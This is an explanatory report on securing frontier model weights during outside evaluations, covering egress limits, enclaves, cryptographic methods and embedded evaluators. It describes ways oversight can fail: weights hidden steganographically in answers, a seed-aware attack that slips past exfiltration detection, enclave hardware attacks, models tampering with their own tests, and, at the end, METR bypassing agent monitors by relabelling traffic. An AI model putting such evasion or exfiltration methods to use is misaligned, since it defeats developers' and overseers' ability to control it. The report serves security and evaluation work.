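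Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to challenge a developer's answer. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Unlike a private evaluator, it can also demand more access if it finds a query account inadequate.

How much more it can demand was still under discussion in the spring. The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules specified that this includes model weights, the infrastructure that hosts them and every level of access a developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the draft, arguing that API tests alone would miss some risks and that clear rules would reduce the danger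 of long legal battles over access.

A rule like this would partly clarify what "appropriate" means, at least for the Commission's own evaluations. But "access to weights" could still mean either a copy or permission to run code alongside the original, and a copy in a government office needs as much protection as one at the developer. The draft would also tie the Commission's access to that of the developer's employees. If a developer followed RAND's advice and let its own staff use the weights only through restricted software, equal access would not give the Commission a copy. Hurel and colleagues' matrix offers little guidance here because it excludes access by regulators.

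### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations.

The conditions on independence matter because a developer that controls access can use that control as leverage over evaluators. OpenAI could legally have blocked any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information. Security is a weak excuse for keeping this power, because a developer can give up most of it without letting anyone closer to the weights.

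Minimum access requirements are harder to reconcile with security. A standard like AEF-1 sets the least access a developer should give evaluators, while RAND's levels define how strong an attacker the developer should be able to stop. Suppose an evaluation requires fine-tuning and the developer has committed to SL3. Handing over a copy of the weights would undermine the security commitment, but offering only a query account would make the test impossible. The developer can meet both requirements only if the evaluator can fine-tune the model without being able to copy the weights.

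## Keeping weights in place while evaluators work on them

With in-place access, an evaluator can fine-tune a model or record its activations without receiving a copy of the weights. The evaluator's code runs on the developer's machines, alongside the weights, and only approved results leave. Because this code is already inside the network barriers, the developer has to control what it may do and how much it can send out.

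### One experiment, from request to result

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, now has in-place access and wants to know whether a model recognises tests. She first writes her experiment on her laptop with a small open model, so she can fix her mistakes without using the developer's computers. The experiment gives the model 2,000 prompts, records the activations of one layer, and trains a probe to tell tests from ordinary conversations.

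She then sends the code to the developer's gateway. The policy engine checks her identity and permissions as before, and another program checks that the code uses only permitted operations. If it does, the code goes to a machine that holds the weights and has no connection to the internet. This machine runs the prompts, records the activations and trains the probe.

The results go to a holding area that Ines cannot open. A program or a member of the developer's staff checks that they match the description she gave beforehand, in this case one probe score per prompt. She then receives the scores, and the machine deletes the activations.

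The deleted data is much larger than the results. If each prompt has 500 tokens and the layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the activations fill about 33 gigabytes, while the 2,000 scores take up eight kilobytes. But if the scores look strange, Ines can't browse the activations to find out why. She has to write another request and wait for its results.

### A fixed menu or free code

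Charnock and colleagues use the term "structured access" for interfaces that let outsiders do more with a model while guarding against misuse. The strictest kind allows only a fixed set of operations, such as "train a probe on layer 40" or "fine-tune on these examples and report the test score". *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting the types of query an interface accepts, so that neither evaluators nor intruders can use it to extract sensitive information.

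A menu of tests is quick to use if it includes the one the evaluator wants, but adding a new test may take longer than the evaluation lasts. The developer also decides which tests are on the menu, so it could leave out those most likely to embarrass it without refusing a request.

The developer has to check operations in combination as well as separately, because an evaluator who gets both a layer's inputs and its outputs can work out some of its weights.

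Evaluators who can run any code they write are not limited to a fixed set of operations. They can devise a method and try it the same day without explaining it to anyone. The developer can read the code first, but a short program may rely on very large software libraries, and it is hard to predict everything a program will do by reading it. Reading the code also reveals the evaluator's method. If the developer skips this step to protect the evaluator's independence, it has to rely almost entirely on the controls on outgoing data.

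### NDIF and nnsight

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a working example of in-place access. It gives researchers free remote access to large open models running on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users can examine and change every step of a model's internal computation using nnsight, a free programming library.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher enters the prompt "The truth is the" into Llama-3.1-8B and sets three numbers in one of its middle layers to 10. This makes the model invert the meaning of its output, for instance producing "lie" instead of "truth".

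In this design, nnsight converts these instructions into an intervention graph instead of running them on the researcher's computer. The graph lists the operations and shows where each one connects to the model's own computation. nnsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF's machines carry out the added operations while the model runs, then return only the values the researcher marked with the command ".save()".

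An intervention graph gives researchers more freedom than a fixed menu of operations and less than arbitrary code. They can combine operations in ways nobody planned, but the server receives a list of those operations before it runs them. A developer could therefore refuse some operations automatically or limit how much researchers save.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model. Because one person's code could interfere with another's, each Garçon user needs a separate running copy of the model. This is expensive, because a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. A developer that let outside evaluators run arbitrary code this way would also have to protect an additional loaded copy of the weights for each evaluator.

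Working in place can also save time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then sends them back. NDIF was much faster for these experiments because it did the editing and measurement on the server. For models with three billion weights or more, it was also faster than a researcher's own session on a computing cluster, partly because NDIF keeps its models loaded. Checking, which NDIF largely doesn't need, is therefore likely to be the slow part of in-place access.

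NDIF can skip most of this checking because its models are open. Its users work with a copy of the weights, so they cannot damage the model for others, but the service has little reason to keep the weights secret when people can download them elsewhere. The project's page for *nnsight* describes writing ordinary Python to read, edit and save any internal value. A developer of a closed model would have to restrict this considerably.

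Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer such a service while keeping their weights secret, and Tlaie and Farrell cite NDIF and nnsight as evidence that the technical means exist. The interface exists, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European service, hosted at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, that ran stably in a pilot with 16 researchers. But running a service for open models doesn't test how well the design would protect a closed model's weights from theft.

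### What fits through an egress limit

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected zone in a given time. It suits model weights because they are so large. Suppose that a developer lets evaluators' results leave the zone at one gigabyte a day, and the model fills one terabyte:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days

A thief would need almost three years to take the whole model, which would probably be out of date by then. Expiry dates make the limit much stronger. If an evaluator's access ends after 28 days, anyone who misuses it can take at most 28 gigabytes, or 2.8 per cent of the weights, which is too little to work as a model.

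The limit has to cover all evaluators together. If 20 accounts each had its own limit of a gigabyte a day, a thief who controlled all of them could take the model in 50 days. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one would halve the time but make the stolen model somewhat worse.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. It expected these limits to become low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". The limits are therefore meant to work even after segmentation has failed, which is a demanding goal because, as of February 2026, Anthropic enforced them in the network instead of in hardware.

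A limit this low also rules out exporting most raw activations. Take a model with 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 two-byte values per token:

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes per token

1 gigabyte ÷ 3.3 megabytes ≈ 305 tokens

So the evaluator could export full activations for about one answer a day. Other results take up much less space:

| What leaves | Size | Amount that fits in one gigabyte |
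|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 3.3 megabytes per token | 305 tokens |
| Activations from one layer | 33 kilobytes per token | About 30,500 tokens |
| Answers of 300 tokens | 1.2 kilobytes each | About 830,000 answers |
| Probe scores | 4 bytes each | 250 million scores |

Evaluators therefore have to analyse activations inside the protected zone and export only summaries. This is a minor limitation if they know what they are looking for, but a bigger one in exploratory work, because a summary leaves out any pattern the evaluator did not think to measure.

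Probe scores are so small that a developer could lower the limit a great deal if evaluators need nothing else. At one megabyte a day, an evaluator could still export 250,000 scores daily, but exporting a terabyte would take more than 2,700 years.

The limit also slows a thief who tries to reconstruct weights from activations. To work out a matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, the thief would need to export about 16,384 inputs and as many outputs, or roughly 1.1 gigabytes. The matrix itself takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so reconstructing it would take longer than copying it directly.

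A limit on outbound data that protects the weights for years is much weaker against distillation. A gigabyte a day is enough for about 830,000 answers, more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, so a rival could collect plenty of training data in an afternoon.

### Hidden data in approved results

An egress limit caps how much data can leave, whatever the data contains. A dishonest evaluator, or an intruder who controls the machine, could hide pieces of the weights in results that look normal, a technique called steganography. Almost any permitted output leaves some room for this, because scores, charts and sentences can all vary in ways a reader would not notice.

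However, the data hidden in a file cannot be larger than the file. Ines's eight kilobytes of scores could carry at most eight kilobytes of weights, so a thief would need 125 million such exports to take a terabyte. For small results, the size limit offers more certainty than any inspection of the contents.

The text a model sends to customers is harder to limit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that data centres often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controlled the machines running a model could hide its weights in ordinary answers by slightly changing the wording.

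One proposal is to check answers by running the model again. A model chooses each token partly at random, but its random numbers come from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second machine should choose nearly the same tokens. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a trusted, isolated server checks a random selection of answers. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the server can process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

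The match is not exact because chips round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of addition. In the researchers' experiments, rounding alone could change about 2 per cent of tokens. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide data within these differences.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model, they calculated that the check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. If a data centre sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, that leaves an attacker at most five:

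1,000 gigabytes ÷ 5 gigabytes per day = 200 days

Without the check, an attacker could move a terabyte out in about a day. The estimate assumes a worst-case attacker, so a real theft might well take longer. But it also assumes that the checking server and the logs can be trusted, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that there is no other way to get the data out.

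A developer also has to decide when these small differences justify an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the earlier method with an alarm set to go off at the first token rated dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every honest series of 250 answers and never caught the simpler of their two attacks.

Their own method combines weak evidence from many answers and accounts for how often honest runs differ. It raised no false alarms and, for each of four open models, caught the simpler attack in all 1,000 simulated series, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

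In the second attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the seed to make the changes look like harmless rounding. On Qwen3-32B, the method always caught this attack at about 0.026 hidden bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attack within 250 answers, even at 0.030 hidden bits per token.

That is a very slow leak. At four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of text is 250 billion tokens:

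250 billion × 0.030 bits ≈ 7.5 billion bits, or 0.9 gigabytes, per day

Extracting a terabyte at this rate would take about three years, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in roughly 8,500 tokens, or fewer than 30 answers of 300 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such rates do not protect small secrets. An intruder might use a stolen key to get into other systems, so the machines that run evaluations should hold as few keys as possible.

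These checks help against an intruder, or a model under test, that has altered the software producing the answers. They help much less against a dishonest evaluator who can run arbitrary code. If the evaluator's approved code hides data in its results, rerunning it will produce the same results, so the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues similarly exclude cases in which a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

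The alarm would also need to be adjusted separately for evaluations, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues base it on honest answers to the same kinds of prompts, and evaluators' prompts are often very different from customers'. If an evaluator changes activations during a run, the checking server has to make the same changes. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies, but the experiments used only open models.

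### Export review and two-person approval

Export review means someone checks results before they leave. Two-person approval requires a second person to agree, so one careless or bribed employee cannot release a file alone. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its controls, and a developer could apply the same rule to exports. The second approval adds little if the second reviewer trusts the first instead of checking the file.

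Review can greatly slow an evaluation. Suppose Ines has 20 business days, and each experiment takes two hours. If she gets each result immediately, she can run four experiments a day, or 80 in total. If she needs one result to plan the next experiment, and approval takes until the following morning, she can run only 20. Evaluators with a single week could run five.

Having a person review small results adds very little protection for the weights. If software automatically released up to ten kilobytes a day, it would take 100 million days to extract a terabyte. A developer can let software check the size and format of small results and ask people to review only larger files or unusual requests. Ines could then run most of her experiments at full speed.

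The damage to independence is harder to fix. The developer's reviewer sees the findings before the evaluator can take them out of the building, so the developer could delay a damaging result and cite security as the reason. A contract can reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for each decision, and letting the evaluator publish the number of refusals. The developer could also ask a third party to review the files, but that party would need vetting too.

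Tlaie and Farrell would let only authorised people release the final results, to prevent sabotage and mistakes. If those people all work for the developer, the evaluator depends on their goodwill. Requiring approval from both the developer and one of the evaluator's staff before any file is released would help.

In-place access also requires trust, because the evaluator cannot see which model the developer has loaded. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file changes. This can show that two tests used the same file. But if the developer's own software calculates the hash, the evaluator still has to trust that software, unless isolated hardware can verify it.

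These controls also take up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff experienced with such safeguards, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. They also recommend audit trails that record which files an evaluator opened and which operations they ran. These records help with investigating a leak, but they also give the developer a detailed account of the evaluator's methods.

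### Copies made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can create a new set of weights as large as the original. If an evaluator fine-tunes all the weights of a one-terabyte model in ten different ways and saves each version, the developer has another ten terabytes to protect. Some versions may also be more dangerous than the original if stolen, because evaluators often train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and a thief would not have to repeat that training.

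Even for its less dangerous models, Anthropic's 2025 security standards required strict rules for copies of weights and allowed storage only on approved systems. For evaluations, this would mean recording who made each copy, where it is and when the system will delete it. Backup software needs the same rules, or it may keep a copy that everyone believes is gone.

Training a small set of extra weights alongside the original model avoids most of the duplication. The extra weights may take up only a few gigabytes and are of little use without the original. However, this method limits the kinds of training an evaluator can try, so it may not reveal everything that full fine-tuning would.

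Deleting a fine-tuned model promptly is safer but makes it harder to repeat a test. The developer can instead keep the original model with the training examples, settings and seed, and recreate the fine-tuned model when needed. These records are small but can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's training data and methods for bypassing safeguards could help people misuse a model if they leaked.

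### Guarded rooms

A developer can also bring the evaluator to the data. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose that evaluators work in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms where intelligence agencies handle secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones and other belongings at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, guards watch the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices.

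Inside the room, evaluators could run any code and look at any activation without asking for approval each time. They would need an export review only for the findings they wanted to take away, so exploratory work would be much easier than with remote access. The room would need either its own powerful computers or a dedicated line to the developer's data centre.

Volkov and colleagues were responding partly to the leak of a model from the French AI company Mistral, which appeared online in January 2024 and had 70 billion weights. Mistral had reportedly shared the whole model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. They acknowledge that neither this leak nor LLaMA's came from an evaluation. The comparison is still reasonable, because a partner who holds a copy can leak it whatever the reason for sharing it.

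The proposal is an opinion piece and does not estimate what the rooms would cost. It suggests they could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, and recommends using existing rooms. It also leaves open how much evaluators' productivity would fall, mentioning 20 per cent, a factor of two and a factor of ten as possibilities. A 20-day evaluation would be worth ten ordinary days if evaluators worked at half their usual speed, but only two if they worked at a tenth of it.

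How independently evaluators can work depends on who runs the room. A developer that owns the computers can record every command, and evaluators who cannot bring in their own drives have to ask someone to load their software. Evaluators could keep more of their work private in a room at a university, but the developer would have to trust the university's guards and equipment.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations to remote ones for security, but in 2025 they thought on-site evaluations were not yet feasible without an international framework. Governments might fear that foreign evaluators would spy on sensitive AI systems. This objection applies mainly to cross-border inspections, and developers have since let some evaluators work inside their companies.

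Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop that can do little except connect to the developer's research system. It has no USB ports or other ways to copy files, so data reaches the evaluator only through the screen. Copying a terabyte of weights by hand at ten characters a second, day and night, would take more than 3,000 years. The developer can also lock the laptop remotely if its user behaves strangely.

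The laptop lets evaluators work from their own offices, which saves them the time of travelling to a guarded room. But it cannot stop someone from filming the screen, which is much faster than copying by hand, so the developer would still need to limit how much raw data the laptop can display.

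## Secure enclaves and encrypted computation

With in-place access, the developer can read the evaluator's private test questions, and the evaluator has to trust the developer about which model is running. Moving the test to the evaluator's machines would instead require the developer to trust the evaluator with the weights.

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. A developer and an outside evaluator can run a test inside it without either of them being able to look in. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, data in the enclave's memory stays encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

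### One test in an enclave

Each chip that can host an enclave contains secret numbers set at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip signs an attestation that includes a hash of the software loaded in the enclave. Changing one line of that software would change the hash.

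*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads two numbers, outputs who has more and deletes everything. They start it in an enclave, check the attestation, and only then send in their balances. In a model evaluation, the secrets are the developer's weights and the evaluator's test.

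Suppose Ines has 2,000 private questions and wants one score. The protocol that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose would work roughly like this:

1. Ines and the developer agree on the program that will run the test, and note its hash.
2. The enclave starts and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
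3. The chip signs an attestation that contains the program's hash and the public key.
4. Each side checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, the developer sends its encrypted weights and Ines sends her encrypted questions. Each also sends the key to its own data, locked with the enclave's public key.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test and releases only the score.

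Schnabl and colleagues also publish the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, customers can check that it is the same model that was tested.

### What both sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could certify a fake chip. The chip's lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders can't inspect them. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the company running the machine would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, but attacks published in 2025 showed that whoever has the machine may be able to break them without the manufacturer's help.

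The agreed program must also be trusted. A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what it does, so someone has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that it produces the same hash. This is awkward when the developer's code for running the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out.

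### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, staff from AISI and Anthropic tested an enclave with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was very small. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's private questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU (GPUs are the chips that run most large models). The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the model. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would usually want to hide.

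Schnabl and colleagues ran a Llama model with eight billion weights in an enclave that had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The enclave caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without an enclave. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed model scored 51 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full model scored 59 per cent, so testing a compressed model may understate what the full model can do.

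GPU enclaves avoid most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion weights on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The enclave slowed it by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight, although badly configured software could lose 30 to 40 per cent. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they tested only speed, not security.

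The slowdown comes mostly from encrypted communication, while the GPU computes at nearly full speed. A model needs hundreds of instructions to produce one token, and each takes extra time to reach the GPU. Software can avoid this delay by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, turning on the enclave made each step take 2.41 times as long without the recording, but only 1.04 times as long with it.

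This is a problem for white-box tests, because tools that copy out activations may not work with a recording. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. On eight H200 GPUs, the enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7 per cent. With vllm-lens, AISI's tool for reading activations, the slowdown was about 33 per cent, so 15 days of computing would take 20. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the supplier of the enclave platform, think a better design could avoid some of the slowdown by recording every layer except the ones under study.

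GLM-5.1 appears to be the largest model that anyone has publicly run in an evaluation enclave. But its weights were already public, so the test did not put any secret weights at risk.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google went further in August 2026, using a model whose weights are secret. The evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Google doesn't publish the size of the model, but the model ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model fitted there at one byte per weight, it has fewer than 80 billion weights.

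| Model in the enclave | Weights | Were the weights secret? | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Up to 1.5 billion | No | Not measured |
| Llama 3.1, compressed | 8 billion | No | About 10% |
| GLM-5.1 | About 744 billion | No | 7%, or 33% when reading activations |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not published | Yes | Not published |

Google's pilot fell short of the design in ways that mostly favoured Google. According to Trask and colleagues' 2026 report, running the model on open functions alone would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed hidden and unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation, so AVERI had to rely partly on Google for its protection against the company.

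Larger models may need several machines. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory between them, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not for two trillion. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. According to the paper on the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages among many GPUs could also reveal facts about a model. Inferring secrets from signs such as timing or memory traffic is called a side-channel attack.

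### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from enclaves using a device placed between a machine's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to a weakness in how current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values without the key.

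Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand parts. On a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted a key that let them forge attestations. An attacker with such a key can pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, so a developer who checked the attestation would find nothing wrong and send the weights to that computer.

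In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out a fix because its enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope. According to *TEE Anchor*, robust hardware fixes are not expected in 2026. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check a machine's location or accept only particular chips known to be in secure buildings. This would stop someone running a forged enclave elsewhere, but not the secure building's staff.

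The location of the machine therefore largely determines whose secrets are at risk. Google's pilot ran in Google's own cloud, so a physical attack by its staff would have exposed AVERI's prompts, while the weights already belonged to Google. If the machine had been in AVERI's office, the weights would have been at risk instead. A developer mainly worried about weight theft should host the enclave itself, but this gives the evaluator a weaker guarantee that its prompts stay private.

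Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to use software alone to extract a root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A developer can refuse to send weights to that generation of chips, but it cannot rule out similar flaws in newer ones.

### Flaws in the program and revealing results

An enclave can also fail because of the software inside it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of the enclaves in which WhatsApp's AI summarises users' messages. The security firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious. For example, the system loaded some settings after the chip had measured the software. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to run malicious code without invalidating the attestation.

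The attestations also did not show when the chip had signed them, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have kept presenting its old attestation from another machine. Meta fixed both problems before launch. An enclave built for a single four-week evaluation will probably get much less scrutiny than a WhatsApp feature.

These flaws are also relevant to a suggested safeguard against models that try to tamper with their own tests. Trask and colleagues speculate in their 2026 report that any change to the test software would alter the enclave's hash and stop the machine. But a chip that measures software only as it loads won't detect later changes, so the safeguard would need continuous measurement.

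Even a flawless enclave releases whatever the agreed program outputs. If both sides approve a program that returns raw activations, the evaluator may be able to reconstruct some of the weights from them. A single score is much safer because it contains so little data, but evaluators often need more than that. AVERI's staff graded the Gemini model's answers themselves, so they needed the full text, and tests like this still need an egress limit.

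### Who could still steal the weights

A sound enclave would limit an intruder who took over Ines's laptop to the results she was allowed to see. It would also stop a dishonest evaluator from copying the weights and an administrator from reading them over the network.

Enclaves are much weaker against people who can open the machine, such as the cloud companies' staff in Habryka's argument. A technician with the right skills and a few hours alone with the machine could try a physical attack, and a state could recruit such a technician. A state might also obtain the manufacturer's keys or know of an unpublished flaw. On RAND's scale, enclaves are a useful extra layer at SL3 but cannot provide SL4 or SL5 by themselves.

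*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes enclaves for white-box tests and calls the underlying technology "production-ready". That is fair for speed, at least on a single machine, but for security it holds only if the weights' owner also trusts the people who guard the building where the hardware is kept.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted computation

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it ran a stated computation without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. It then runs Ines's prompt and produces a proof that those weights gave the answer. Ines can check the proof on her own computer. The weights never leave the developer's machines, but the developer has to see her prompts to run them, so her test is not private.

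Producing the proofs is slow. Schnabl and colleagues put one such system at "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave approach. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. For Ines's questions, that would come to:

2,000 answers × 15 minutes = 500 hours

She could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. If the developer had to commit to all its answers first and had faked 10 per cent of them, fifty random proofs would have a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of exposing at least one fake, and would take 12.5 hours. But GLM-5.1 has about 57 times as many weights as that model. If proving time grew in proportion, each proof would take about 14 hours.

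Fully encrypted computation hides both the weights and the prompts while the model runs. One version splits every number between computers whose owners must not collude. Suppose a weight is 3, and the developer gives one computer the number 10 and the other −7. To multiply the weight by 4, each computer multiplies its own number, which gives 40 and −28. These add up to the correct answer, 12, and neither computer's numbers reveal the weight. If the 4 must also stay secret, the computers have to exchange messages for each multiplication, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token.

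PUMA, a system of this kind from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. Homomorphic encryption, the other main approach, needs only one computer but usually much more computation.

Newer systems are probably faster, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such privacy tools, including enclaves, still needed to be more efficient for large computations. For now, zero-knowledge proofs may be useful for spot checks on smaller models, while fully encrypted computation is far too slow to evaluate a frontier model.

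### Repeatable tests and exploratory research

Enclaves work best for tests that stay the same. Once both sides have approved Ines's benchmark, she can run it on ten models, or repeat it a year later, and the hash will show that the program hasn't changed. The developer can also predict what the results will look like.

In exploratory research, each result may suggest a different experiment. Every change to the program changes its hash, so both sides have to review it again. The 2024 pilot spent about 27 minutes on everything except computing, for a tiny test. If each of 80 experiments took that long to approve:

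80 × 27 minutes = 36 hours

Charnock and colleagues noted that enclaves still required everyone to be online at once, so staff from both organisations would have to spend that time together. Trask and colleagues likewise concluded in 2026 that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also finds a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

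One way to avoid repeated reviews is to approve a general tool once and let the evaluator vary the requests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface inside the enclave that provides signals from the model's internals but never the raw weights. The interface is still a design, and attestation would show only that the right interface was running, so the developer would still need to check requests in combination.

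*Auditor in a box* describes a more flexible tool, an open-source language model that works inside an enclave and runs agreed commands on private data. It might be able to search activations that Ines isn't allowed to see and report anything unusual. But its reports would be text, which could contain hidden data, and Ines would have to rely on the model to judge which patterns were worth mentioning.

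## Evaluators working inside the company

Enclaves suit tests that the evaluator and the developer can agree on in advance. An evaluator who wants to follow up an odd result will often do better in the developer's office, close to the models, the logs and the engineers who built the models. Someone who works there on the developer's equipment is called an embedded evaluator. METR placed the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to host outside teams.

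### A desk, a laptop and a badge

Until now Ines has used her employer's laptop, whose condition the developer has largely had to take on trust. When she moves into the developer's office, she gets one of its locked-down laptops. Her new account belongs to the developer's own identity system, so an intruder who breaks into her employer's network can't use that access to log in as her. She also has less reason to object to monitoring software on the developer's machine, although the software can reveal her methods.

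Ines's access grows at the same time. An extranet partner has a few listed connections, and as an outside tester she had one, which carried prompts and answers. If she now has to judge whether the company supervises its AI agents properly, she may need the monitoring system, its source code, training records and internal documents. Each of these requires a new network connection, and some lead on to other systems. She can also talk to employees, and a firewall can't filter those conversations. An engineer might run a script for her or mention where the team keeps its training files.

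In security terms, an evaluator working inside the company is more like a new employee than a supplier. Her new permissions might bring her closer to the model weights, but working in the office does not, because developers normally keep the weights in data centres.

### METR at Anthropic

Much of the public detail about these arrangements comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. Its lead author also led the paper that proposed access levels AL1 to AL3.

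In the March pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its staff's AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so METR could bypass the monitors by changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic. A separate bug, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours, left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator with a query account would have had little chance of finding it.

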